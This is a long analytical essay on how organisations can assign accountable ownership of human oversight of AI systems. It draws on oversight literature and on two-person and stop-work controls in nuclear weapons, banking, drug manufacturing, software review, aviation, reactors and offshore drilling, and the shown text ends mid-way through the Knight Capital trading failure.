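# Assigning accountable ownership of human oversight over AI systems

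## What it means to own the oversight of an AI system

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means people watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hospitals apply it to software that reads brain scans, and employers apply it to software that scores job interviews. Its main purpose is to reduce the risk of harm, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The accountable owner of this oversight is the one named person who must answer for how an organisation oversees the system, even when others do the work. An overseer is anyone who monitors the system, approves its actions or intervenes in them, and may also be the owner.

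Researchers do not fully agree on what oversight includes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which people both monitor a system and intervene in it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly as supervision, typically with the authority to influence the system. It treats monitoring the system's performance as an additional task that the same person may or may not have. Someone has to monitor the system under either definition, but the disagreement is a good reason to list monitoring as a separate duty, since the person with the power to intervene may not be responsible for it.

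### Acting, stopping and watching

The right to act is the authority to launch a system, widen its permissions or let a given action take effect. The right to stop is the authority to halt a system or an action without first getting anyone's consent. The duty to monitor is an assigned obligation to watch a system's behaviour and respond to what one sees. The two rights are permissions, so someone who holds only the right to stop does nothing wrong by going a month without looking at the system, but someone with the duty to monitor would be neglecting that duty.

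Different people can hold the right to act, the duty to monitor and the right to stop, as a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues shows. An AI tool examines head scans for bleeding and gives each one a probability score. A radiology governance committee has the right to act, and decides which groups of patients the hospital will use the tool on. Clinical safety officers have the duty to monitor the tool for drift, a gradual decline in its performance. The clinical lead has the right to stop, and suspends the tool for the affected conditions if a pattern of errors appears. The radiologist has a little of all three, but only for one scan at a time, because she checks the tool's finding and can override it. One person can fill several of these roles, and in a small clinic a single doctor might fill them all.

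Organisations have standard controls to keep one person from acting alone. Four-eyes control requires a second person to review and approve an action before it takes effect. Dual-key control gives two people each a part of the means, so that neither can act alone. Segregation of duties gives the steps of one process to different people, so that nobody can start, approve and conceal an action. All three restrict the right to act, but someone who holds the right to stop can use it without anyone's agreement.

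### Doing the work, answering for it, being liable for it

The safety officer who reads the hospital's dashboard is doing a task, but that alone does not make her accountable for the tool. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what he did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a board, a regulator or the public. This definition gives a usable test of ownership. A supposed owner has little ownership of the oversight if nobody can say to whom she must explain herself, or what might happen to her if the explanation is poor.

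Legal liability concerns who must pay or suffer a penalty under the law, and it can fall on a party who did nothing wrong. Johnson notes that strict liability holds people responsible for outcomes they could not control. If the hospital's tool misses a bleed, the safety officer may be the person who was monitoring it, the clinical lead may have to explain the failure to the board, and a court may order the hospital or the vendor to pay. An organisation can assign the duties to monitor and explain on its own chart, but it cannot settle legal liability that way. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their account of moral responsibility as a legal one, since legal definitions vary between fields of law and between countries.

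### The problem of many hands

People have long argued that sharing responsibility across a team, the usual alternative to naming one person, tends to leave nobody answerable. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He thought the usual responses, which rely on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distort the idea of moral responsibility.

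Thompson extended the argument to large organisations in general in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). If we hold only the organisation responsible, either all its members are equally to blame or all of them are excused. If we look for responsible individuals instead, each can say that someone else would have done the same thing. This is often true, because people in organisations are replaceable, but accepting it as an excuse would excuse everyone. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of other sufficient causes.

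He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Nobody in particular may have caused the environmental harm of an oil spill, but somebody did fail to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, a dozen people will have contributed to an AI hiring system's discrimination, but only one may be responsible for the fairness dashboard going unopened in March.

Thompson concedes that the harm often still exceeds what individuals can fairly answer for. He proposes designating particular people in advance to monitor how the organisation works and to make or recommend changes. If they neglect this, everyone will know whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. He sees the irony that this involves even more people, though their duties are more precise. He also finds it hard to choose them, because overseers should be independent and know the organisation well,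 but the people who know it best tend to depend on friends inside it.

One reason to name the people responsible for oversight in advance is that it is much easier to do before anything has gone wrong. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 provides some support for this. It deliberately declined to assign individual blame, and according to one of its co-chairs, a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission.

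AI adds more parties among whom responsibility can be spread. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), accountability for AI fails when it is diluted among roles, teams and levels of an organisation, or when blame is shifted onto other people, end users or the AI system itself. Where AI agents create further agents to do parts of a job, responsibility may never rest with anyone.

A formal result also points towards a single decider. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports work by Braham and van Hees on decisions roughly like the *discursive dilemma*, in which several people judge options, such as job candidates, against several criteria. Braham and van Hees asked when such a procedure could avoid both outcomes for which nobody is responsible and "fragmentation", where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. They found that it can do so only if one person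 determines the decision.

This narrow result does not establish that one person should hold every power over an AI system, and the theorem does not address whether a lone decider decides well. But it does show that dividing the powers has a drawback. An organisation that has one person launch the system, another monitor it and a third decide when to stop it has chosen fragmentation, perhaps for excellent reasons, and someone still has to be accountable for whether these roles work together.

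### The responsibility gap

The many-hands problem arises in any large organisation. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) raised a further problem, specific to machines that learn. He starts from the premise that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

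A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting and his firm loses money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own parameters to suit the traffic, and that nobody could have predicted what it would do. No one has enough control to take the blame. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or live with a gap in responsibility.

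In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers whether a human overseer could fill the responsibility gap, and he dismisses the idea. The software exists for places that have no expert pathologist, so requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would defeat its purpose. This is a serious objection to oversight in which a person approves each output, but it does not apply to oversight by a person who decides where to use the software, tracks its error rate and can withdraw it.

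Johnson argues that deciding to use a machine nobody can fully control does not force people to accept that nobody will answer for it, which is a separate decision. People assign responsibility through job descriptions, professional codes, laws and shared expectations, and they can do the same for learning machines. Whether a responsibility gap appears "depends on human choices not technological complexity". On this view, a gap in an organisation's oversight is something the organisation made and could close.

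I think Johnson is right that we can make somebody answer for an AI system, and this is the point that matters for assigning oversight. But it does not refute everything in Matthias, because it does not show that it is fair to blame that person for one unpredictable output.

The owner of an AI system's oversight can fairly answer for the decision to launch the system, the permissions it had, whether anyone was monitoring it and whether the stop mechanism worked. People control these things even when they cannot predict what the system will do.

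*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents a proof that, under formally specified conditions, accountability is impossible even with good arrangements. The proof applies only where those conditions hold, so it gives no general reason to avoid naming an owner.

### What an overseer needs

Assigning someone to oversee an AI system does not make them able to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for an overseer to be effective, meaning good enough at reducing risk in the particular setting.

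The first is causal power, which means the overseer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power she needs depends on the context. A factory robot may need a stop button, and a button that does not work gives her only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. For a tool that ranks university applications, it may be enough that she can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.

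The overseer also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to make a decision. She must be able to tell that a risk is imminent and know what would avert it, though she need not know everything. She needs self-control, meaning the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can dull work, if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles would make any normal person's mind wander. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she must want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must fill posts with the best candidates and also oversee the software's fairness may find that the two aims conflict.

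On this account, the first three conditions are what it takes to be morally responsible, and effectiveness also requires fitting intentions. If that is right, an overseer whom an organisation names but gives no working controls can neither prevent harm nor fairly be blamed for it. Critics of such arrangements call her a scapegoat. Limited experimental evidence suggests that people in this position notice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how overseers see themselves, but it leaves open how well they would perform.

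Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into something closer to a form that an organisation can fill in. For each group of overseers, the organisation describes their competence (the knowledge and skills they need), authority (such as the power to halt the system), responsibility and intentions. "Responsibility" has a plainer meaning here than in Sterz and colleagues' account. It covers the tasks an overseer must perform, the thresholds for a decision and the procedure for escalating a problem. Authority corresponds to causal power, and competence to part of epistemic access. Self-control has no separate entry, so anyone using the form should add a question about workload and attention.

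The team tried the form on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Because the framework's own designers ran these exercises, the results show that the form is usable but not that it prevents accidents. The hiring exercise did reveal a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally designated overseers. The completed form also shows how easily a power can be left out. The hiring manager, who sees each applicant's score, can ignore the software but has no stated power to switch it off. A technician and a compliance officer can each stop it, but nobody is assigned to decide when it may run again.

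### The questions an assignment must answer

An assignment of oversight should therefore put a name, or a role that one identifiable person fills at any given time, against each of these questions:

- Who may start it? This includes widening the system's permissions later, which can matter as much as the launch.
- Who watches it? The answer should cover what the person looks at, how often, and what she must do when something looks wrong.
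- Who may stop it? If several people may, each should know that she need not wait for the others.
- Who may restart it? Restarting is an exercise of the right to act, so the power to stop a system does not automatically include it.
- Who must report a failure, and to whom? In the hospital example the clinical lead informs the digital health team and the vendor. The duty needs some care in its design, because Sterz and colleagues suspect that overseers who must file a report after every override may leave a bad output alone if they doubt that they can justify the change.

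## Requiring two people to agree before an action

An organisation can limit the right to act by requiring a second person to agree first. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces this practice back at least to the guarding of valuables in the nineteenth century, though people tend to associate it with nuclear weapons. In 1855 a British railway company carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks. It kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody on the train could open the safes. A thief got a wax impression of the London key from an accomplice at the company. He made one himself of the Folkestone key, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard, and stole the gold on the train.

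As on the railway, one person at an American bank could in practice get hold of both keys to a safe-deposit box. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants often handled both the bank's key and the customer's, sometimes with the customer out of sight. The committee worried mainly about liability, because if a bank's staff had used both keys, the bank would struggle to show that they had not emptied the box.

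Two-person controls also differ in whether the second person has to judge the action. Someone who holds half of a vault combination doesn't need a view on whether the vault should be opened, whereas approving a batch of medicine for sale requires a judgement about the medicine. An organisation that copies one of these controls for an AI system should know what problem the control was built to solve.

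### Nuclear weapons: watching each other work

The U.S. Air Force (2020) keeps its nuclear weapons in "no-lone zones", where nobody may work alone. Each member of a two-person team must be certified as personally reliable, have finished the safety training and be assigned to that particular task. Each must also be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure by the other, so they watch each other's work as it happens. If one does something wrong, the other must act at once to stop it, whether it is sabotage or a mistake.

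A two-person rule can easily omit the requirement that the second person understand what they are watching. Pedersen notes that a 1979 report sponsored by a US Navy weapons centre called for a two-man rule without this requirement, whereas Air Force instructions have included it since at least 1993. The same issue later arose in aviation. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the Alps, and US regulators responded by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected that the stand-in might know nothing about flying and might have passed weaker background checks than a pilot. Such a person could perhaps open the door for the captain, but might not recognise the start of a deliberate descent.

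The Air Force also restricts who can be paired with whom. Two people with only interim reliability certificates cannot form a team, and the guard at the entrance does not count as the second person for someone inside. People the Department of Energy has cleared for "Sigma 14" information, which covers ways of defeating a weapon's safeguards, cannot join a team with access to a weapon. Staff must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing. This lets the Air Force find weaknesses in the control before anyone exploits them.

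The stated aim of the two-person concept has become more modest. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described the concept as a way to ensure that a lone individual cannot perform a wrong act. In the 2020 instruction, the aim is to minimise and detect opportunities for a lone individual to do so, which is more realistic.

### Thor: two governments with a veto each

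The Thor missiles in Britain posed a different problem, because two governments claimed a say over the same weapon. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the United States stationed 60 of these nuclear missiles in Britain under a 1958 agreement. The Royal Air Force operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. The two governments had to decide jointly to launch a missile. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear launch by withholding its key.

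Each officer received orders through his own country's chain of command. He could refuse to turn his key if his government had not authorised the launch, but he had no role in judging the other government's decision. The purpose was partly political, as British ministers were under pressure from the Labour opposition and wanted a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

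The physical separation was weaker than the agreement suggested. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force began fixing the fault in all the missiles. Britain later learned that a certain combination of accidents could at one time have launched many American missiles together. One former launch officer recalled that devising ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently with constructive intentions.

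The two vetoes were also unequal. Only one American serviceman took part in each launch, and Twigge and Scott think it is perhaps not impossible that a British crew could have armed a missile without him. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British. A dual-key arrangement can give both sides an equal veto on paper even when one side could take the other's key.

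### Minuteman: launch votes from separate crews

Two officers sit in each underground Minuteman missile launch control centre, and the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both to authenticate an order before they start to carry it out. According to the National Park Service, the launch switches at one preserved Minuteman site are 12 feet apart, which made it impossible for one officer to turn both keys. The Minuteman system also adds a second pair of people at another location.

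When both officers in a crew turn their keys, they send the missile a single launch vote. A launch takes two votes from separate crews, as Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for the Air Force. Requiring the second crew's vote guards against two officers conspiring to launch, which nothing inside their own bunker would prevent.

The other crews can also block a vote. At least two centres must normally be able to monitor each missile site and inhibit a launch there, and a crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must immediately begin to inhibit it. A lone vote starts a timer of at least 30 minutes, which gives the other centres time to notice it and intervene. The timer would hardly be necessary unless a lone vote could take effect when it ran out. An officer quoted by Wiese says that one crew cannot launch by themselves, but that seems to depend on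 somebody in another centre being awake and watching.

The safety rules also cover cases where only one centre can still monitor and inhibit the missiles. The Air Force then normally removes that centre's launch codes and leaves it only the inhibit code, so its crew can stop a launch but not start one. The rules make an exception for periods of advanced readiness, when commanders care more about being able to launch.

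However, Wiese points out that several centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. The system has to prevent launches the president has not ordered, but also ensure that those the president has ordered go ahead.

The keys and votes do not restrain the president. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) describes the president as the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons, and the department's safety standards aim to prevent accidental and unauthorised launches. The president may ask military advisers for their views, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the advisers must then transmit and implement the order. An earlier edition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that the president does not need Congress's agreement either.

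The two-person rule governs the execution of a launch order. A launch officer's formal job is to check a code that shows whether the order is genuine. She must refuse a false order, but she has no authority to refuse a genuine one, even if she thinks it is a terrible idea.

### Banking: makers, checkers and directors

Banks use a control called maker-checker for payments. One employee, the maker, enters the recipient, account number and amount. The payment waits until a second employee, the checker, approves it. The software should prevent the maker from approving his own entry. The checker can reject the payment or send it back. If she corrects the amount herself, someone else should approve the corrected version, because she is now its maker.

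Requiring a second person to approve payments is meant to catch typing errors and stop a dishonest employee from paying himself. A checker who sees only the payment screen may notice an extra zero, but she can't tell a fictitious supplier with a plausible name from a real one. She also needs the invoice or the customer's instruction, preferably from a source other than the person who entered the payment.

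Banks do not always work out what a second signature on a cheque is for. Pedersen quotes a US government document on computer security that illustrates the two-person rule with two officials signing a large cashier's cheque, and he complains that the document never explains what the second signature protects. An official who thinks she is confirming that the first signature is genuine will check different things from one who thinks she is confirming that the bank owes the money.

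Two-person control gives less protection against outsiders who use force, because they can threaten both people. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An insider had told the robbers who the two were, and the robbers poured a flammable liquid over them until they cooperated. In 2004 a gang threatened the families of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast, who both held keys to the vault, and took £26.5 million. An organisation has to know exactly who holds such keys, but these robberies are a reason to be careful about publishing their names.

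Article 13 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive allows authorities to license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business. This requirement is much looser than maker-checker. The second director can see the whole business, but the article does not list decisions that need both directors' consent, so what she can refuse depends largely on the bank's own rules.

Such a requirement is usually meant to prevent one person from dominating a bank, and to ensure that someone else can run it if that person falls ill. It does not catch mistaken payments. A bank that checks every payment twice could still have a single reckless chief executive who lends its capital to his friends. The American nuclear arrangements include a detailed version of maker-checker but have no equivalent of Article 13.

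### Medicines: one group makes, another releases

Drug manufacturers separate making a product from deciding whether to release it for sale. In the United States, section 211.22 of the federal drug regulations requires a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels and finished products. The unit can also review production records for errors and check that any errors were fully investigated.

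The quality unit usually reviews the written record of each production step, the test results and any reports of departures from the approved process, rather than watching every step. It has a less direct view than the nuclear technician who watches her colleague's hands, but the records cover the whole job, and the unit can compare them with a specification written beforehand. It can refuse to release an entire batch. The main aim is to catch errors, but keeping the unit separate from production also protects its decision from a production manager who has promised a delivery date.

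The European Union goes further and makes an individual responsible for the decision. Under Annex 16 of its guide to good manufacturing practice, a Qualified Person must certify each batch before it can go on sale. She can rely on other people's checks and the company's quality system, because nobody could repeat all the work alone, but she remains responsible for the certification. The American regulation gives the authority to a unit and lets the company decide who in it signs. Thompson's problem of many hands is a reason to prefer the European version, because it is harder for a named certifier to say that the department approved the batch.

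The same factory may also use two-person control to prevent theft. Pedersen describes a 2013 study by Bunn and Glynn of how companies guard the active ingredients of controlled drugs such as morphine. Two authorised employees must enter the vault together, confirm the weight of what they take and accompany it through the plant. Their signatures show where the morphine went, and the Qualified Person's certificate is evidence that the tablets are safe to swallow, so neither can replace the other.

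Bunn and Glynn also found that security managers relied on employees' professional licences as a deterrent. They thought the industry was showing a "halo effect", in which people stop checking on colleagues who have passed vetting.

### Software: approving a change before it goes live

Software teams commonly require one programmer to approve another's work. A colleague reads the lines the author wants to add or remove, looks at the results of automatic tests, and approves the change or asks for corrections. Hosting services such as GitHub can block the change from joining the main version of the program until someone other than the author approves it. A team can require a separate approval before releasing the new version to users.

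A code reviewer sees the change in detail but often sees little of its effects. A two-line edit to a settings file may look harmless and still take down a service because of how the rest of the system uses the setting. The reviewer can refuse the change as it stands, though the author may be able to find a more agreeable reviewer. Code review mainly catches mistakes, but it can also stop an insider from slipping in malicious code if the software enforces the review requirement.

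People commonly get around this rule in two ways. An author may get one version of a change approved and then add to it, so GitHub offers a setting that cancels an approval when the change is altered. Administrators may also be able to bypass the rule. Pedersen discusses Terry Childs, a network administrator who locked San Francisco's city government out of its own network. Code review would not have helped, because he did not need anyone's approval to change the passwords.

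The computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built a stricter system, called ISE-T, for administrators with this much power. Two administrators do the same task separately on copies of the machine, and the software applies the result to the real machine only if the two results are equivalent. Neither can approve the other's work without doing the task too. But this doubles the labour for every job, which is presumably why most teams settle for review.

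### Purpose, independence and delay

| Arrangement | Main purpose | Independence of the second person | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon handling | Prevent sabotage and error | Separately certified, but on the same team | Small, since both work at once |
| Thor keys | Settle disputed authority | Takes orders from another government | Small at launch, but large if the warhead is in storage |
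| Minuteman votes | Prevent an unauthorised launch | Another crew in another place, under the same command | Small for a genuine order, and at least 30 minutes for a lone vote |
| Maker-checker | Prevent fraud and error | Often a colleague in the same department | Minutes or hours |
| Batch release | Prevent error, and resist pressure to ship | A separate unit or a named certifier | Days or weeks |
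| Code approval | Prevent error, and sometimes malice | Usually a teammate | Minutes to days |

The kind of independence the second person needs depends on the purpose of the rule. To prevent malice, the two people should be unlikely to conspire. Bunn and Glynn found that some casinos require staff from different parts of the organisation to agree on a count of cash, often with a state gaming official watching. To catch errors, the second person needs to be competent and to check the evidence independently, because two honest people who read the same wrong figure will both approve it. Where authority is in dispute, she needs a separate chain of command. The American officer at a Thor base could fill this role without being good at spotting British mistakes, as long as no British officer could order him to turn his key.

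Code review is probably the least independent of these arrangements, because the reviewer often sits beside the author and will later want her own changes approved. This closeness can help in catching ordinary mistakes, since a teammate knows the program better than a stranger would. But code review is a poor defence against pressure from a deadline that the whole team shares. Drug regulators avoid that problem by giving the decision to people outside production.

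People under time pressure tend to weaken controls that cause delay. The original plan for the Thor missiles was to store the warheads separately, which would have kept custody clearly in American hands. But preparing a missile would have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at Lakenheath and 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already fitted. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the decision was made to fit the warheads. The US secretary of state had been warned that "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys".

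A drug company can wait much longer for a check. A standard sterility test takes about two weeks, and the batch can stay in a warehouse until it is finished. Software teams are somewhere in between. They can usually wait until morning for an approval, but not when the website is down, so they need an emergency procedure. Even for nuclear weapons, the Air Force permits departures from the two-person concept when there is an immediate threat to people or to the security of a weapon, and it requires staff to report them. Without a recognised exception of this kind, people will invent their own and probably not write it down.

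### What carries over to AI systems

Batch release is the best model for the launch of an AI system. The person who approves the launch should see the test results, any incidents during testing and any departures from the plan. She should compare them with criteria that the organisation set before it knew the results. She needs the power to reject the launch, and she should not report to the manager whose deadline depends on it. In the earlier hospital example, the governance committee could still decide which patients the scan-reading tool is for. A named certifier would then confirm that the version on the hospital's computers is the one that passed its tests.

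The organisation also has to decide whether the certifier's refusal binds its most senior people. If the chief executive can order a launch and the certifier can only confirm that the order is genuine, the certifier's role is like that of a Minuteman officer. The organisation may want this arrangement, but it should not then claim that a second person reviewed the decision to launch.

Widening a system's permissions is more like changing code. Suppose an AI assistant can read a company's email, and the product team now wants it to send replies. The request should state exactly what the assistant will be able to do, and any change to the request should cancel any approval already given. Neither the person who asks for the permission nor an administrator acting alone should be able to grant it.

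For changes that can wait, the organisation could add a delay modelled on the Minuteman timer. It would announce an approved permission a day before it takes effect, and anyone who holds the right to stop could block it in the meantime. This only works if somebody has the duty to read the announcements. The rule for a lone launch centre should also apply. When the second approver is on holiday, the remaining person should lose the ability to widen permissions but keep the ability to halt the system.

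For single actions, such as a refund or a message to a customer, the natural model is maker-checker, in which the AI system proposes the action and a person approves it. The checker needs the customer's original complaint as well as the system's summary, because from the summary alone she can only check whether it is consistent with itself. A request that nobody answers should lapse. Otherwise, ignoring a request would approve it, which takes less effort than reviewing it.

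An AI system does not count as one of the two people. If it proposes a payment and one employee approves it, only one person has looked at the payment. This may be enough for a small refund. But an organisation that replaces its human maker with software and keeps one human checker no longer has four-eyes control, even if the form still has a box for each role. To keep that control, two people must approve what the system proposes, as the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric identifications.

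## Letting one person stop, and assigning someone to watch

Requiring a second person's consent makes sense for an action that can wait, but much less for a stop, because the harm may continue while the first person looks for the second. Many industries therefore let one person stop an action that took two people to start. Similarly, one crew in the Minuteman system can inhibit a launch that normally takes votes from two.

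This asymmetry assumes that delay makes the harm worse and that stopping leaves people safer than carrying on. Both assumptions are usually true of a suspicious payment, but the second is often false of an aeroplane in flight. The right to stop an AI system is also of little use if nobody is watching it, because an organisation could give forty people that right and still learn about a failure from a customer.

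### Airline dispatch

An aircraft dispatcher works on the ground, planning each flight with its captain and following it to its destination. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), section 121.533 of the US aviation rules, makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a domestic flight. A related rule, *Responsibility for dispatch release* (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations), has the two sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely. Either can therefore keep the aircraft on the ground by declining to sign.

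After the release, the dispatcher must monitor the flight's progress and send the captain any information needed for safety. If either of them thinks the flight cannot continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel it or redispatch it (send it on under a changed plan). Neither has to persuade the other. The dispatcher's power to stop a flight is also a duty, so he would be at fault if he let a flight leave that he thought was unsafe.

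The asymmetry weakens once the aircraft is in the air. According to a legal interpretation by the FAA (2010), a dispatcher in an emergency during flight must notify the captain, find out what the captain has decided and document the decision. The dispatcher cannot declare an emergency against the captain's judgement, and may declare one only if the captain cannot be reached. The FAA also cites a rule that allows for cases where continuing may be safer than not continuing, even after the captain or dispatcher has identified an unsafe condition.

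This makes sense because stopping a flight means choosing a runway given the weather and remaining fuel, and the captain has to land on it. The dispatcher still has the useful power to raise a problem and require an answer on the record.

An airline can weaken the captain's authority without formally changing it. After investigating the 2000 crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which killed all 88 people aboard, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that airlines refrain from suggesting continued flight for the sake of the schedule, according to the FAA's *AC 120-101 CHG 1*. A similar rule would suit AI systems. Someone with a revenue target should not contact the person who is deciding whether to shut the system down.

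### The pilot who monitors

Airline pilots also split acting and watching between them. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, while the pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, and speaks up if something is wrong. The two can swap roles between flights, but the captain remains in command either way. Airlines used to call the pilot monitoring the "pilot not flying", a name that left out the duty to monitor.

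Who can stop an operation depends on how dangerous stopping it would be. At many airlines either pilot can call for a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away, and the pilot flying must comply. But many airlines let only the captain abandon a take-off, because heavy braking at high speed is dangerous. Above a speed that the crew calculates beforehand, the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway, so the crew should normally continue even if an engine fails.

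### Reactor operators

Operators can "trip" a nuclear reactor, shutting it down rapidly by inserting its control rods. Good practice is to let them do this without fear of blame when they face conditions they do not understand. One person's decision may be enough to trip the reactor, and an automatic system also trips it when certain measurements cross preset limits.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) describes the duty to monitor in much more detail than most job descriptions do. The operator should have an unobstructed view of the control panels and pay attention to the plant at all times. He should not leave the surveillance area to talk to a colleague, or for personal reasons, until a qualified person has relieved him. The plant should define this area, preferably with sketches, and specify what the two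 operators must tell each other at the handover. One operator should not cover two reactors at once.

However, an operator can pay attention without understanding what he sees. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The NRC afterwards required plants to provide a shift technical adviser, who has engineering training and helps the shift supervisor work out what is happening. The adviser does not normally operate the controls, which leaves her free to think about the plant as a whole. Operators can shut the reactor down without her consent, so adding a second watcher did not make the reactor harder to stop.

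A machine can also be given the power to refuse an action. Newer US rules, set out in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, allow a nuclear reactor to adjust its output to demand if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse demands that would threaten safety. The same rules require a qualified person to supervise most changes to the reactor core, and the plant may not assign that person other duties at the time. An organisation could similarly set an automatic limit on an AI system's spending and free whoever watches a risky change from other work.

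### Range safety

The range safety officer at a rocket launch can destroy the rocket if it strays towards people, but does not launch it. He works for the launch range, and his job is to protect people on the ground, whether or not the satellite reaches orbit. When the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, its two boosters flew on uncontrolled until the range safety officer destroyed them.

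The range safety officer has no time to debate whether to destroy a rocket in flight, and a mistake could mean losing a very expensive rocket for no reason. Ranges therefore set the limits of safe flight before launch, and the officer compares the rocket's path with them. Many American rockets now carry automatic systems that make this comparison and destroy the rocket if it crosses the limits. Someone still has to answer for the limits, but no longer has to react within seconds.

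### Stop-work authority offshore

Under the rules in the eCFR, companies operating American offshore oil and gas facilities must give all personnel the responsibility and authority to stop work, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) introduced this requirement in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). Anyone told to stop must do so immediately.

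Restarting work is more restricted. One person on each facility has "ultimate work authority", and work can resume only when that person determines that the danger does not exist or has passed. Someone must then record the decision in writing as soon as practicable. Everyone on the facility must always know who holds this authority, including when it passes to someone else. If several facilities work together, one person must hold it over the whole operation.

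BSEE wrote these rules after the blowout of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers on the *Deepwater Horizon* rig in April 2010. But workers on the rig already had stop-work authority under company policy. To test whether the well was sealed, they lowered the pressure inside it, and the pressure in the drill pipe kept rising when it should have stayed at zero. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for this, got a reassuring result from another pipe, and went on to replace the heavy drilling mud, which had been holding back the oil and gas, with seawater.

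The most plausible reason nobody stopped the job is that those in charge of the test had convinced themselves the well was safe. Fear of reprisal and the pressure of a late, expensive project may have contributed, but removing them would not have made the test result easier to interpret. A right to stop work that depends on recognising imminent danger is weak when the danger is ambiguous. A safer rule would have halted the work automatically after an unexplained test result until someone outside the crew had explained it. An AI team could likewise agree to pause the system whenever error rates jump without explanation, so that no junior employee has to declare the launch a failure.

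### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of a software fault. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US securities markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains in detail how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings, so the account is the regulator's.

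The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete, and did not test Power Peg again. Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused a marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the installation, and no written procedure required a review.

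From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight employees. The emails referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate. The emails contained the information they needed, but none of the recipients was responsible for monitoring them.

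When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without end. Senior employees soon saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts, but they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the account's $2 million limit, so staff had to know it already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, and the account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from.

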